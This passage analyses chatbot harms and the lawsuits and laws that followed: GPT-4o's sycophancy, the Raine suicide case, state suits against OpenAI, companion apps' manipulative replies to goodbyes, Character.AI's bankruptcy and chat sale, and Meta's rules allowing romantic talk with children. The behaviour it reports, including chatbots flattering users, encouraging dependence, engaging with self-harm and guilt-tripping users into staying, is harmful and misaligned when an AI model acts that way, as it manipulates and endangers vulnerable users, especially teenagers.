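Return visits are an ambiguous measure, because people return to products that are useful and also to ones that are habit-forming. Staff who were worried about the model had only their impressions to set against the favorable number, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The company said afterward that it would add such tests and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the other results looked good. This changes its controls, at least on paper, by giving staff who dislike a model's manner a recognized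 reason to delay it.

### GPT-4o after the withdrawal

OpenAI replaced the update with an earlier version of GPT-4o, which could also flatter users. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian without a high-school diploma, spent about three weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT and came to believe he had made a discovery that broke modern cryptography. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. The state also alleges that ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory further, and that he bought one immediately.

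One man's logs can't show how common this was. Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "yes" is often the right answer to an ordinary question.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer by default.

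The protest showed OpenAI that it could lose customers by giving ChatGPT a safer manner. Many people liked GPT-4o for its prose or humor and came to no harm, so the protest doesn't prove that the company restored a dangerous product for money. But the users most attached to the model were also the most likely to pay to keep it, and some of them were presumably the people OpenAI had most reason to worry about.

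### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot discussed methods with him, offered to write a note and discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning. In one reply, which Florida's complaint repeats, ChatGPT said it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings."

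The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If so, the company could detect the danger but failed to respond adequately. No person stepped in, and the conversations continued.

In an amended complaint in October 2025, the Raines say that OpenAI's written rules in 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before the release of GPT-4o, they say, OpenAI instructed the model not to change the subject or end such a conversation. In February 2025, it took suicide off its list of prohibited content and listed it instead among risky subjects that required extra care. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen messages a day in January to about 300 a day in April. The family argues that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking.

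The same changes can be defended because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person more alone than before. A counselor wouldn't hang up at the first mention of death, but would also be expected to direct the caller to other help and notice if the calls went on for months. The family says OpenAI relaxed the refusal without building a reliable replacement. The company's internal discussions of the 2024 and 2025 rules would be strong evidence of whether engagement was the motive.

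The Raines' other main allegation is that OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. The Florida Attorney General's Office makes the same allegation and adds that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. It quotes an employee who said that colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch."

This is damaging, but it may be less closely connected to Adam's death than it first appears. The team that described its tests as "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons. Another month of that work might not have included a long conversation with an unhappy teenager. To connect the haste with the death, the plaintiffs will need to show that a proper schedule would have included tests of such a conversation. Adam also died two weeks before the update that OpenAI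 withdrew, so the company's apology for that update doesn't cover the version he used.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025, denying that it caused Adam's death and attributing any harm to his misuse of the product. It said he had shown signs of serious risk for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also relied on its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's permission and prohibited users from using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

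The hundred referrals are a serious point in OpenAI's favor, but they also mean that ChatGPT detected the danger about a hundred times and continued the conversation. The argument about parental permission is weaker, because a company that doesn't check ages should expect some 16-year-olds to use its product without permission.

Other families have since sued. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization, had already filed a dozen complaints with other lawyers in California's state courts, and it added four on October 14, 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Many of the earlier cases are now in a single coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, and the organization expects the new ones to join them. Coordination lets one judge settle questions that the cases share, so a ruling against either side will affect many cases at once.

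### The adult mode

OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's restrictions after the Raines sued, then announced that it would relax them. On October 14, 2025, Altman wrote on X that the company had made the chatbot restrictive out of caution about mental health, but had now been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases." He said ChatGPT would be able to act more like a friend for people who wanted that. Verified adults would also be able to get erotica from December, under what he called the principle of treating adult users like adults.

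Two weeks later, Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, wrote in a New York Times essay that Altman had declared the mental-health problems under control without publishing evidence, and he asked for proof. He had no moral objection to letting adults have erotica. OpenAI had prohibited it after his team found in 2021 that users of a text-adventure game built on the company's technology were producing large amounts of sexual material, some of it involving children.

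The day before the essay appeared, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. OpenAI also said that its newest model gave far fewer bad answers in such conversations. Adler wanted to know whether the number of people in trouble was falling, which requires repeating the same measurement over time. The request was fair, because Altman had claimed improvement and a single estimate can't show it.

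For an adult mode, OpenAI also had to identify which users were adults. In January 2026 it began using age prediction, software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the hours the user is active, how long the account has existed and the age the user gave. When the estimate was uncertain, the user got the more restricted version. Adults wrongly classed as minors could prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

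Age prediction was a commercial choice as well as a safety control. Asking everyone for identification would catch more minors, but it would drive away adults who don't want to show a passport to use a chatbot. Prediction inconveniences only the minority that the software misjudges. Its errors become more serious as the adult version becomes less restricted. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult in January got ordinary ChatGPT, but with an adult mode the same error could have given him erotica.

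OpenAI missed its December date for adult mode and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. It postponed the launch again in early March and shelved the plan indefinitely later that month.

OpenAI said it delayed the mode in March to concentrate on work that mattered to more users. When it shelved the mode, it said it wanted more research on the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Press reports gave other reasons. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's own well-being advisers had objected in January, with one warning of a "sexy suicide coach," and that the age-prediction system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. The Financial Times reported that employees and investors were also uneasy.

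Both sets of reasons could be true. OpenAI would have found it awkward to admit that its age check wasn't good enough for erotica, because it relied on the same check to keep teenagers out of ordinary ChatGPT. Investors' unease is also evidence that commercial pressure can favor a restriction. Erotica would have brought in some subscribers, but it would have put a company with many business customers in the same news stories as Grok.

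OpenAI doesn't seem to have revived the plan. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI did release the friendlier personality, the other half of Altman's announcement. It drew much less opposition than the erotica, although the lawsuits are mostly about attachment and flattery, with little about sex.

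### A separate ChatGPT for teenagers

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens and tried to enroll young users automatically, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026). This version has tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content. It also isn't allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Parents who link their accounts can block use during certain hours and get alerts in a few high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations.

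In response to the launch, the technology writer Mike Elgan argued in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) that OpenAI had admitted it could switch off harmful features and was choosing to leave them on for adults. His argument is too hasty for many of the restrictions, because an adult novelist, for example, has a good reason to want a violent scene. It is more persuasive about pretended affection. An adult can want that too, but a lonely 40-year-old man is not obviously safer than a 17-year-old boy with a chatbot that claims to care for him.

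Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for children, soon tested the teen version and found that promised protections weren't working, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. The group found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk, as Bonifacic reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026). It urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until the company could offer a safe product for teenagers. Like the reporters' tests of Grok, the group's tests don't show how often the protections fail for ordinary users.

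The findings also create a legal risk for OpenAI. Before August, a parent who felt misled could point mainly to general assurances. OpenAI has now promised specific protections to a specific group, and a tester can check each one. Companies have an unfortunate incentive to say less about safety, because that leaves a state's lawyers fewer claims to challenge, but parents need the details.

### Florida's complaint

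On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI and Altman. The 83-page complaint has ten counts. Four are brought under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the others include negligence, design defect, failure to warn and public nuisance. The complaint opens with OpenAI's web page on parental controls, and the state's lawyers wrote "Not so" beneath it.

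The Florida Attorney General's Office lists several kinds of statement that it considers deceptive and sets facts against them.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to Florida | What Florida cites against it |
|---|---|
| Safety is core to the company's mission | The former co-leader of a safety team told the board that safety came third, behind products and revenue and then research on capabilities |
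| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Researchers posing as teenagers got detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets and self-injury |
| Its models go through adequate safety testing | GPT-4o had one week of evaluation instead of months |
| ChatGPT can handle complex tasks, including in health and business | It has invented court cases, given wrong tax advice and misjudged medical emergencies |

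Florida also calls it deceptive for ChatGPT to say "I" and to use emotional language, since it has no human feelings.

These claims aren't equally strong. Courts tend to treat broad boasts, such as saying that safety is core to a company's mission, as sales talk that no sensible buyer relies on. The statement about teenagers is more promising for the state because it is specific, it addresses worried parents, and "by default" implies that parents don't need to do anything. But OpenAI can point out that "helps" doesn't guarantee a result. The claim about the word "I" is probably the hardest to win, since few adults think a person is typing the replies.

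Florida's complaint also never mentions the age-prediction system that OpenAI had introduced five months earlier. It says that free ChatGPT had no gatekeeping or age verification whatsoever. That may be defensible, because prediction isn't verification, but a judge will want to know how well the system worked. Much of the material about Altman comes from magazine articles and former colleagues. The state can now ask for OpenAI's own records, which matter more than press reports.

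Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and under state law a company acts willfully if it should have known its conduct was deceptive. The state says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 young children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Counting one for each of two million users would raise it to $20 billion, a large sum even for a company the complaint values at more than $850 billion. Florida is also seeking damages and orders that would make OpenAI warn users of the risks and get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13.

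Florida is suing Altman personally as well as OpenAI. The company can treat a fine as a cost of business, but a chief executive may think harder about overruling his safety staff if he might have to pay for it himself. Florida will first have to prove that Altman did overrule them. State prosecutors are conducting a separate criminal investigation, which they opened after reading the conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in the Florida State University shooting, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

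### Eight more states, and then Texas

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical. Bernard and Hendrix compared the eight complaints and found that all make the same central charge, that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without good grounds. The states also allege that the company gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+, that users can easily get around some of the protections, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

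The states allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to manipulate users into depending on ChatGPT and using it more. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents the same things, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update suggests that the flattery was an accident of training. The New York Times's report on return visits better supports the states' case, because it describes how people at OpenAI noticed the flattery and the company released the model anyway.

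The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Steven Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, recommended hiring a private law firm for a contingent fee, so the firm's pay would depend on what the state recovers. This arrangement lets a small state sue a rich company, but it also gives the firm a reason to prefer a large payment to a well-designed safeguard.

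OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. It also asked states for policies that would apply "to the entire AI industry — not just one company," as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The request is self-interested but also reasonable, because if a court made only ChatGPT colder and stricter, some teenagers who want a flattering friend would move to a chatbot with weaker protections.

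Altman was blunter about the trade-off in October, when he told Politico that society should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers and for people's freedom to decide for themselves. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted the remark when she announced her lawsuit and said that she and her colleagues refused to accept it. Society accepts some deaths from cars and medicines, so the principle isn't outrageous, but the makers of those products have to warn buyers about known dangers, and the states' main complaint is that OpenAI didn't.

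The Associated Press noted that all the allegations in these cases might date from before the teen version appeared in August. Later improvements wouldn't erase penalties for earlier statements, but they could persuade a judge that a court order is less necessary. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is any safer, and they can cite Common Sense Media's tests, published a week before they sued.

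Texas followed with a lawsuit on October 23, also naming Altman. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, a ban on minors using ChatGPT, and approval of new models by a court-appointed expert, as Smalley reported in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026). The last demand would give an outsider a veto over OpenAI's launches, which goes well beyond correcting a misleading advertisement.

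*Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was in a close race for the US Senate when he sued, and that Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, was backing his campaign. Paxton is a Republican, as are the attorneys general in seven of the eight October states. Politics may help explain which company a state sues, but it doesn't affect whether ChatGPT was as safe for teenagers as OpenAI told their parents.

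## Character.AI and Meta: chatbots sold as companions

OpenAI says ChatGPT began flattering users partly because of a mistake in training, but companies that make companion apps sell attachment deliberately. A user can talk for months with a character that plays a friend, lover or therapist, while the company earns money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases.

Users can become so attached to a chatbot that tightening a restriction hurts the company. In February 2023, the companion app Replika stopped offering erotic role-play. Some users described feelings close to grief, and within weeks the company restored the feature for existing customers.

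Some apps also use the relationship as a selling point. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of companion apps, found that Paradot told users they would get a "smarter, more emotionally aware" companion if they paid. Another app, Linky, put daily rewards on its subscription page, so users who collected them every day were likely to see the subscription offers each time.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

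*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, examines the moment when a user tries to leave. In data from three chatbots, users signaled to the app that they were about to leave by saying goodbye in roughly 12% to 23% of conversations, and did so more often in long ones.

The researchers then tested six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a character before sending a goodbye from a prepared list. The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two people checked every reply for tactics such as guilt or neediness. They found such tactics in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's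 headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps. It is based on replies to a scripted user, although the researchers call the farewells "real" in the abstract.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built a companion chatbot and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

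| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward (average) | Seconds stayed (average) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to tell | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

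The paper summarizes the largest effect as up to 14 times more messages, but the multiple is so large because people wrote almost nothing after a neutral farewell. Hinting at something more to tell kept people in the chat for another three or four messages and about 80 seconds. Curiosity explained the response to the hint, and anger helped explain why people kept writing after the other tactics. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time for any tactic. In a sample of participants who kept writing, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

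The ratings in the last column suggest that customers won't punish every kind of manipulation. They objected to pleading and to the imaginary grab, so a company has a commercial reason to remove those tactics. But the tactic that kept people chatting longest didn't measurably increase their intention to quit, complain to others or hold the company liable.

The audit can't show that companies intended these replies. xAI did instruct its companion Ani to be jealous, but a model trained on fiction and human conversation might produce a clingy goodbye without such an instruction, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open. Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid such replies if it wants to, but a company that judges its product by time spent in the app has little reason to look for them.

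### Dependence, and what nobody has shown about lasting harm

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer experiment, which tested the effects of talking to a warm chatbot repeatedly. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions ranging from cold to very warm, and these participants had short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

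At first, participants rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the warmer models scored about 6 points higher on both sadness when conversations ended and desire for AI companionship in the future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level. A company that tests a friendlier chatbot only in single sessions will therefore overestimate how much people will like it after a month and miss the growth in attachment.

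The month of warm conversation had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 of a standard deviation.

Evidence from Character.AI users is more worrying but harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using the chatbots intensively tended to spend less time with other people and report lower well-being. The associations were small. The study measured time with other people only in the second survey, so it cannot show whether chatbots displaced friends or people who were losing friends turned to chatbots.

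For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and most also shared parts of their chats. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Interviews like these show what can happen but not how often. There is also some evidence that companions are less habit-forming than critics suppose. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

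None of these studies shows that companion apps cause lasting psychological damage. The Harvard experiments measured only minutes of use, and all the participants described above were adults, whereas the best-known lawsuits involve teenagers. De Freitas and colleagues leave both adolescents and long-term harm to future research.

However, the lack of an average effect doesn't rule out severe harm to a few people. If an app with 20 million users severely harmed one in 100,000, it would harm 200 people, but a trial of 2,000 users would probably include none of them.

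### How Character.AI sold its characters

In 2021, Noam Shazeer and another former Google engineer founded Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI. Shazeer later said that large companies saw too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. That gave the startup an advantage, since it had no reputation to lose and Google had a search business to protect. Investors valued Character Technologies at $1 billion in 2023.

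Users could create a character and publish it for others to talk to. The company promoted characters that "feel alive," and Shazeer said the technology would help many people who were lonely or depressed. A notice in the chat told users that everything the characters said was made up. The notice cost little, but it was a weak control because a character could insist in its next message that it was a real person.

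The service accepted users from the age of 13 in the United States. According to Megan Garcia's complaint, the app had a 12+ rating in Apple's store until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17+. In an October 2026 court notice, state attorneys general said the company had sold the app as harmless entertainment despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious risks, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported. The age rating matters to that claim because many parents check little else before allowing a download.

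### The Garcia case, Google and the settlements

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in 2023 and died in February 2024, aged 14. His mother alleges that he had romantic and sexual conversations with a character modeled on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, and that he told it about his suicidal thoughts. She says the app neither alerted his parents nor ended the conversations. The company expressed condolences, denied the claims and said that Setzer had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them explicit.

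On the day Garcia sued, in October 2024, Character.AI announced new protections, including a pop-up that directed users to a crisis line when they mentioned self-harm. Such a pop-up is cheap and simple to build, and the company could have added it before it let 13-year-olds use the service.

The May 2025 ruling that let Garcia's product claims proceed also kept Google in the case. Google had rehired Shazeer and his co-founder in August 2024 and licensed the startup's technology, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Much of the money reportedly went to buying out shareholders. Google has said that it and Character.AI were separate companies and that it had no role in designing or managing the startup's models. Garcia alleged that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google and left after Google judged it too risky to release.

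If her account is right, Google benefited from an experiment it had been unwilling to run under its own name. It could watch a smaller company release the product, then license the technology and rehire the people. The case ended before a trial could test her account.

Other families sued, including some in Texas and Colorado. One mother told a Senate committee in September 2025 that Character.AI had pushed her into arbitration and argued that its terms limited its liability to $100. The company denied offering her $100 or claiming such a limit in her case.

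In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. Karandeep Anand, its chief executive at the time, said that minors made up less than 10% of its users and that he expected to lose some of them. The company gave up some customers to remove a large legal risk, but it still had to establish which users were under 18.

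In January 2026, Character.AI and Google told courts they had agreed to settle the Garcia case and cases in Texas, Colorado and New York. They didn't disclose the terms. The settlements ended the litigation for the families and probably brought them some money, but no jury decided whether the app was defective. Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month.

### What bankruptcy does to an unpaid claim

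Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The families' lawsuits and the expense of running the service both contributed to the bankruptcy.

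When a company files for bankruptcy, most lawsuits against it automatically pause. Someone who says the product injured her must file a claim with the bankruptcy court by a deadline. She still has the right to an ordinary trial court's decision on an injury or wrongful-death claim, but winning there doesn't entitle her to immediate payment. States can usually continue consumer-protection cases, though they can't collect penalties outside the bankruptcy.

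Lenders with collateral come first, up to the value of that collateral. The lawyers and advisers who run the bankruptcy come next, followed by certain wages and taxes. An injured person normally waits with the ordinary creditors, such as suppliers, and they divide what is left in proportion to what each is owed. Suppose $35 million is left, ordinary creditors are owed $50 million and injured people have claims worth $90 million. Everyone gets 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $4 million claim receives $1 million. (These figures are invented.)

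A family that received its settlement well before the bankruptcy filing can generally keep it, but one still waiting for payment joins the other creditors. If the company has liability insurance, the insurer may pay claims that the company can't. The pause on lawsuits usually protects only the bankrupt company, so a plaintiff with a good claim against Google could pursue it separately.

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer would get the app without the lawsuits, and people with claims would seek payment from the sale proceeds. Buyers pay more on these terms, which helps creditors as a group. But a person who discovers an injury years later could have nobody to sue. A federal appeals court limited this risk in 2016, when it ruled that the new General Motors couldn't use such a sale to block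 claims from people who hadn't received proper notice.

A bidder called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, brand and models with an offer of over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration," according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the offer was cash. Disney, which had demanded a year earlier that Character.AI remove Disney characters, bid $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. If Disney pays entirely in cash, the two sales will raise about $45 million in cash before bankruptcy costs, which is less than the debt.

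Character.AI is a close real example of a judgment-proof company, but less than two years before the bankruptcy filing became likely, enough of Google's money had passed through the company to pay many claims. A startup can make its investors rich and still have very little left by the time injured customers can collect.

### Whose chats were for sale

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the company's planned sale of chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the data included sexual conversations, confidences to characters posing as therapists, and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The company had told users in its privacy policy, "we do not sell personal information."

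An earlier draft of the sale contract left out all nine conditions the states had set to protect users, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). Smirks and Pangs then signed a $10 million agreement that would transfer the chats without further consent and end the existing privacy promises at closing, Rijo reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026). The buyer was a company formed one day before its bid, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026).

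After the auction, Character.AI said that the buyer would run the service and needed the chats so that users could keep their histories. It also said that no accounts or data of under-18 users would transfer. This is a concession to the states, but the accounts of children who said they were adults when they signed up may still transfer. A hearing on both sales was due on December 7 and 8.

Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to the data behind its models. This is a good point, because deleting a child's chats won't necessarily remove what a model learned from them. But a failing app loses users and value every week, and the people with unpaid injury claims need a high sale price. Some of them also have the strongest reason to oppose selling the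 chats.

### Meta's approved rules

Meta had a far larger safety staff than Character.AI and far more to lose. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," that defined acceptable chatbot behavior for staff and contractors building and training the products. The standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to describe a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

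Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked. A spokesman also acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

Meta's problem was a rule it had approved, though companies usually explain a chatbot scandal as a failure to follow the rules. At xAI, people who saw a danger had trouble finding someone with the authority to act, but Meta had the written standards, reviewers and approvals that a well-run company is supposed to have. An auditor who checked only whether the chatbots followed the standards could have passed one that flirted with a 13-year-old. A contractor who marked such a reply as unacceptable would have been departing from the instructions.

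The line between romance and sexual desirability was specific enough that somebody must have thought about where to put it. The standards did say that they didn't necessarily describe ideal or even preferable replies. The approvers may also have missed the passages on children, since senior people rarely read all of a 200-page document and a bad example can slip through when each department checks only its own part. If so, their approval was a very weak safety control.

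The written record made it possible to trace the decision. A company's lawyers may conclude that it is safer to write less down. That would protect the company in court, but the people training its chatbots would have to guess what the rules are.

### What Meta's executives wanted

Reuters also reported, citing former employees, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers for being too cautious in launching companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal had found in tests that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the replies its chatbots gave to under-18s in a month. If minors received 100 million replies that month, 20,000 of them would have contained sexual content.

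Internal Meta messages from early 2024 became public in January 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. Meta's head of child-safety policy had written that letting adults talk to romantic characters depicted as minors was neither advisable nor defensible. According to notes of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted the company to emphasize choice and "non-censorship" and to be less restrictive than staff had proposed. According to a March message, employees had pushed for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but the leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

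Meta said New Mexico's selection of documents was misleading. It pointed out that the same records show Zuckerberg wanting to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers and to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters. This fairly answers the claim that he wanted no limits, but it doesn't explain the refusal of parental controls, which would have taken nothing away from adults. The messages are mostly other people's accounts of what Zuckerberg thought, so they are weaker evidence than an instruction in his own words.

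A company can ban "explicit" talk and still permit "romantic or sensual" talk. Executives could have believed they had protected children while the people who wrote the detailed rules allowed everything the ban didn't cover.

After the Reuters report, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and discussions of self-harm and eating disorders. In October 2025 it announced parental controls, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. New Mexico's trial began soon afterward and ended in the $375 million verdict over Meta's social media platforms.

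### Does the states' settlement cover chatbots?

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that its social media platforms were addictive and dangerous to children, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). It also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta (2026) presented the deal as a new industry standard and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

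Based on those descriptions, the settlement is about social media and may not restrict how a chatbot talks to a teenager. The states began the main case in October 2023, only weeks after Meta introduced its AI characters, and complained about features such as endless feeds and notifications. The settlement could still affect Meta's chatbots because they run inside Instagram and Messenger. A time limit on the whole Instagram app, for instance, would also limit chatbot conversations there.

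A settlement normally includes a release, in which the states give up certain claims. If the release covered only the features in the lawsuit, the states could still sue over the chatbots, but if it covered everything on Instagram that might harm minors, Meta could argue that it had already settled some chatbot claims.

### New duties for companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referrals to crisis services. From July 2027, they must report each year how many referrals they made.

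The operator must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, so a case can be worth bringing even if the loss is small.

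These duties would have addressed parts of the Garcia complaint, especially the absence of a crisis procedure. They don't clearly prohibit the "romantic or sensual" conversations in Meta's standards, because a chatbot could have those conversations without telling a child to do anything explicit. SB 243 also doesn't stop a companion chatbot from hinting at a secret when a user says goodbye. An early version of the bill targeted designs that reward users unpredictably to keep them engaged, but legislators removed that part. The extra duties apply to users the operator knows are minors, which gives companies some reason to avoid finding out users' ages.

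Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in October 2025. It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said the bill could amount to a total ban for minors. He was probably right, because no developer can promise that a chatbot will never produce a harmful reply, though some parents would have welcomed a ban.

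New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. The state attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Compliance with the reminder rule is easy to check, but users can easily ignore the reminders, and those in love with a chatbot generally already know it isn't human.

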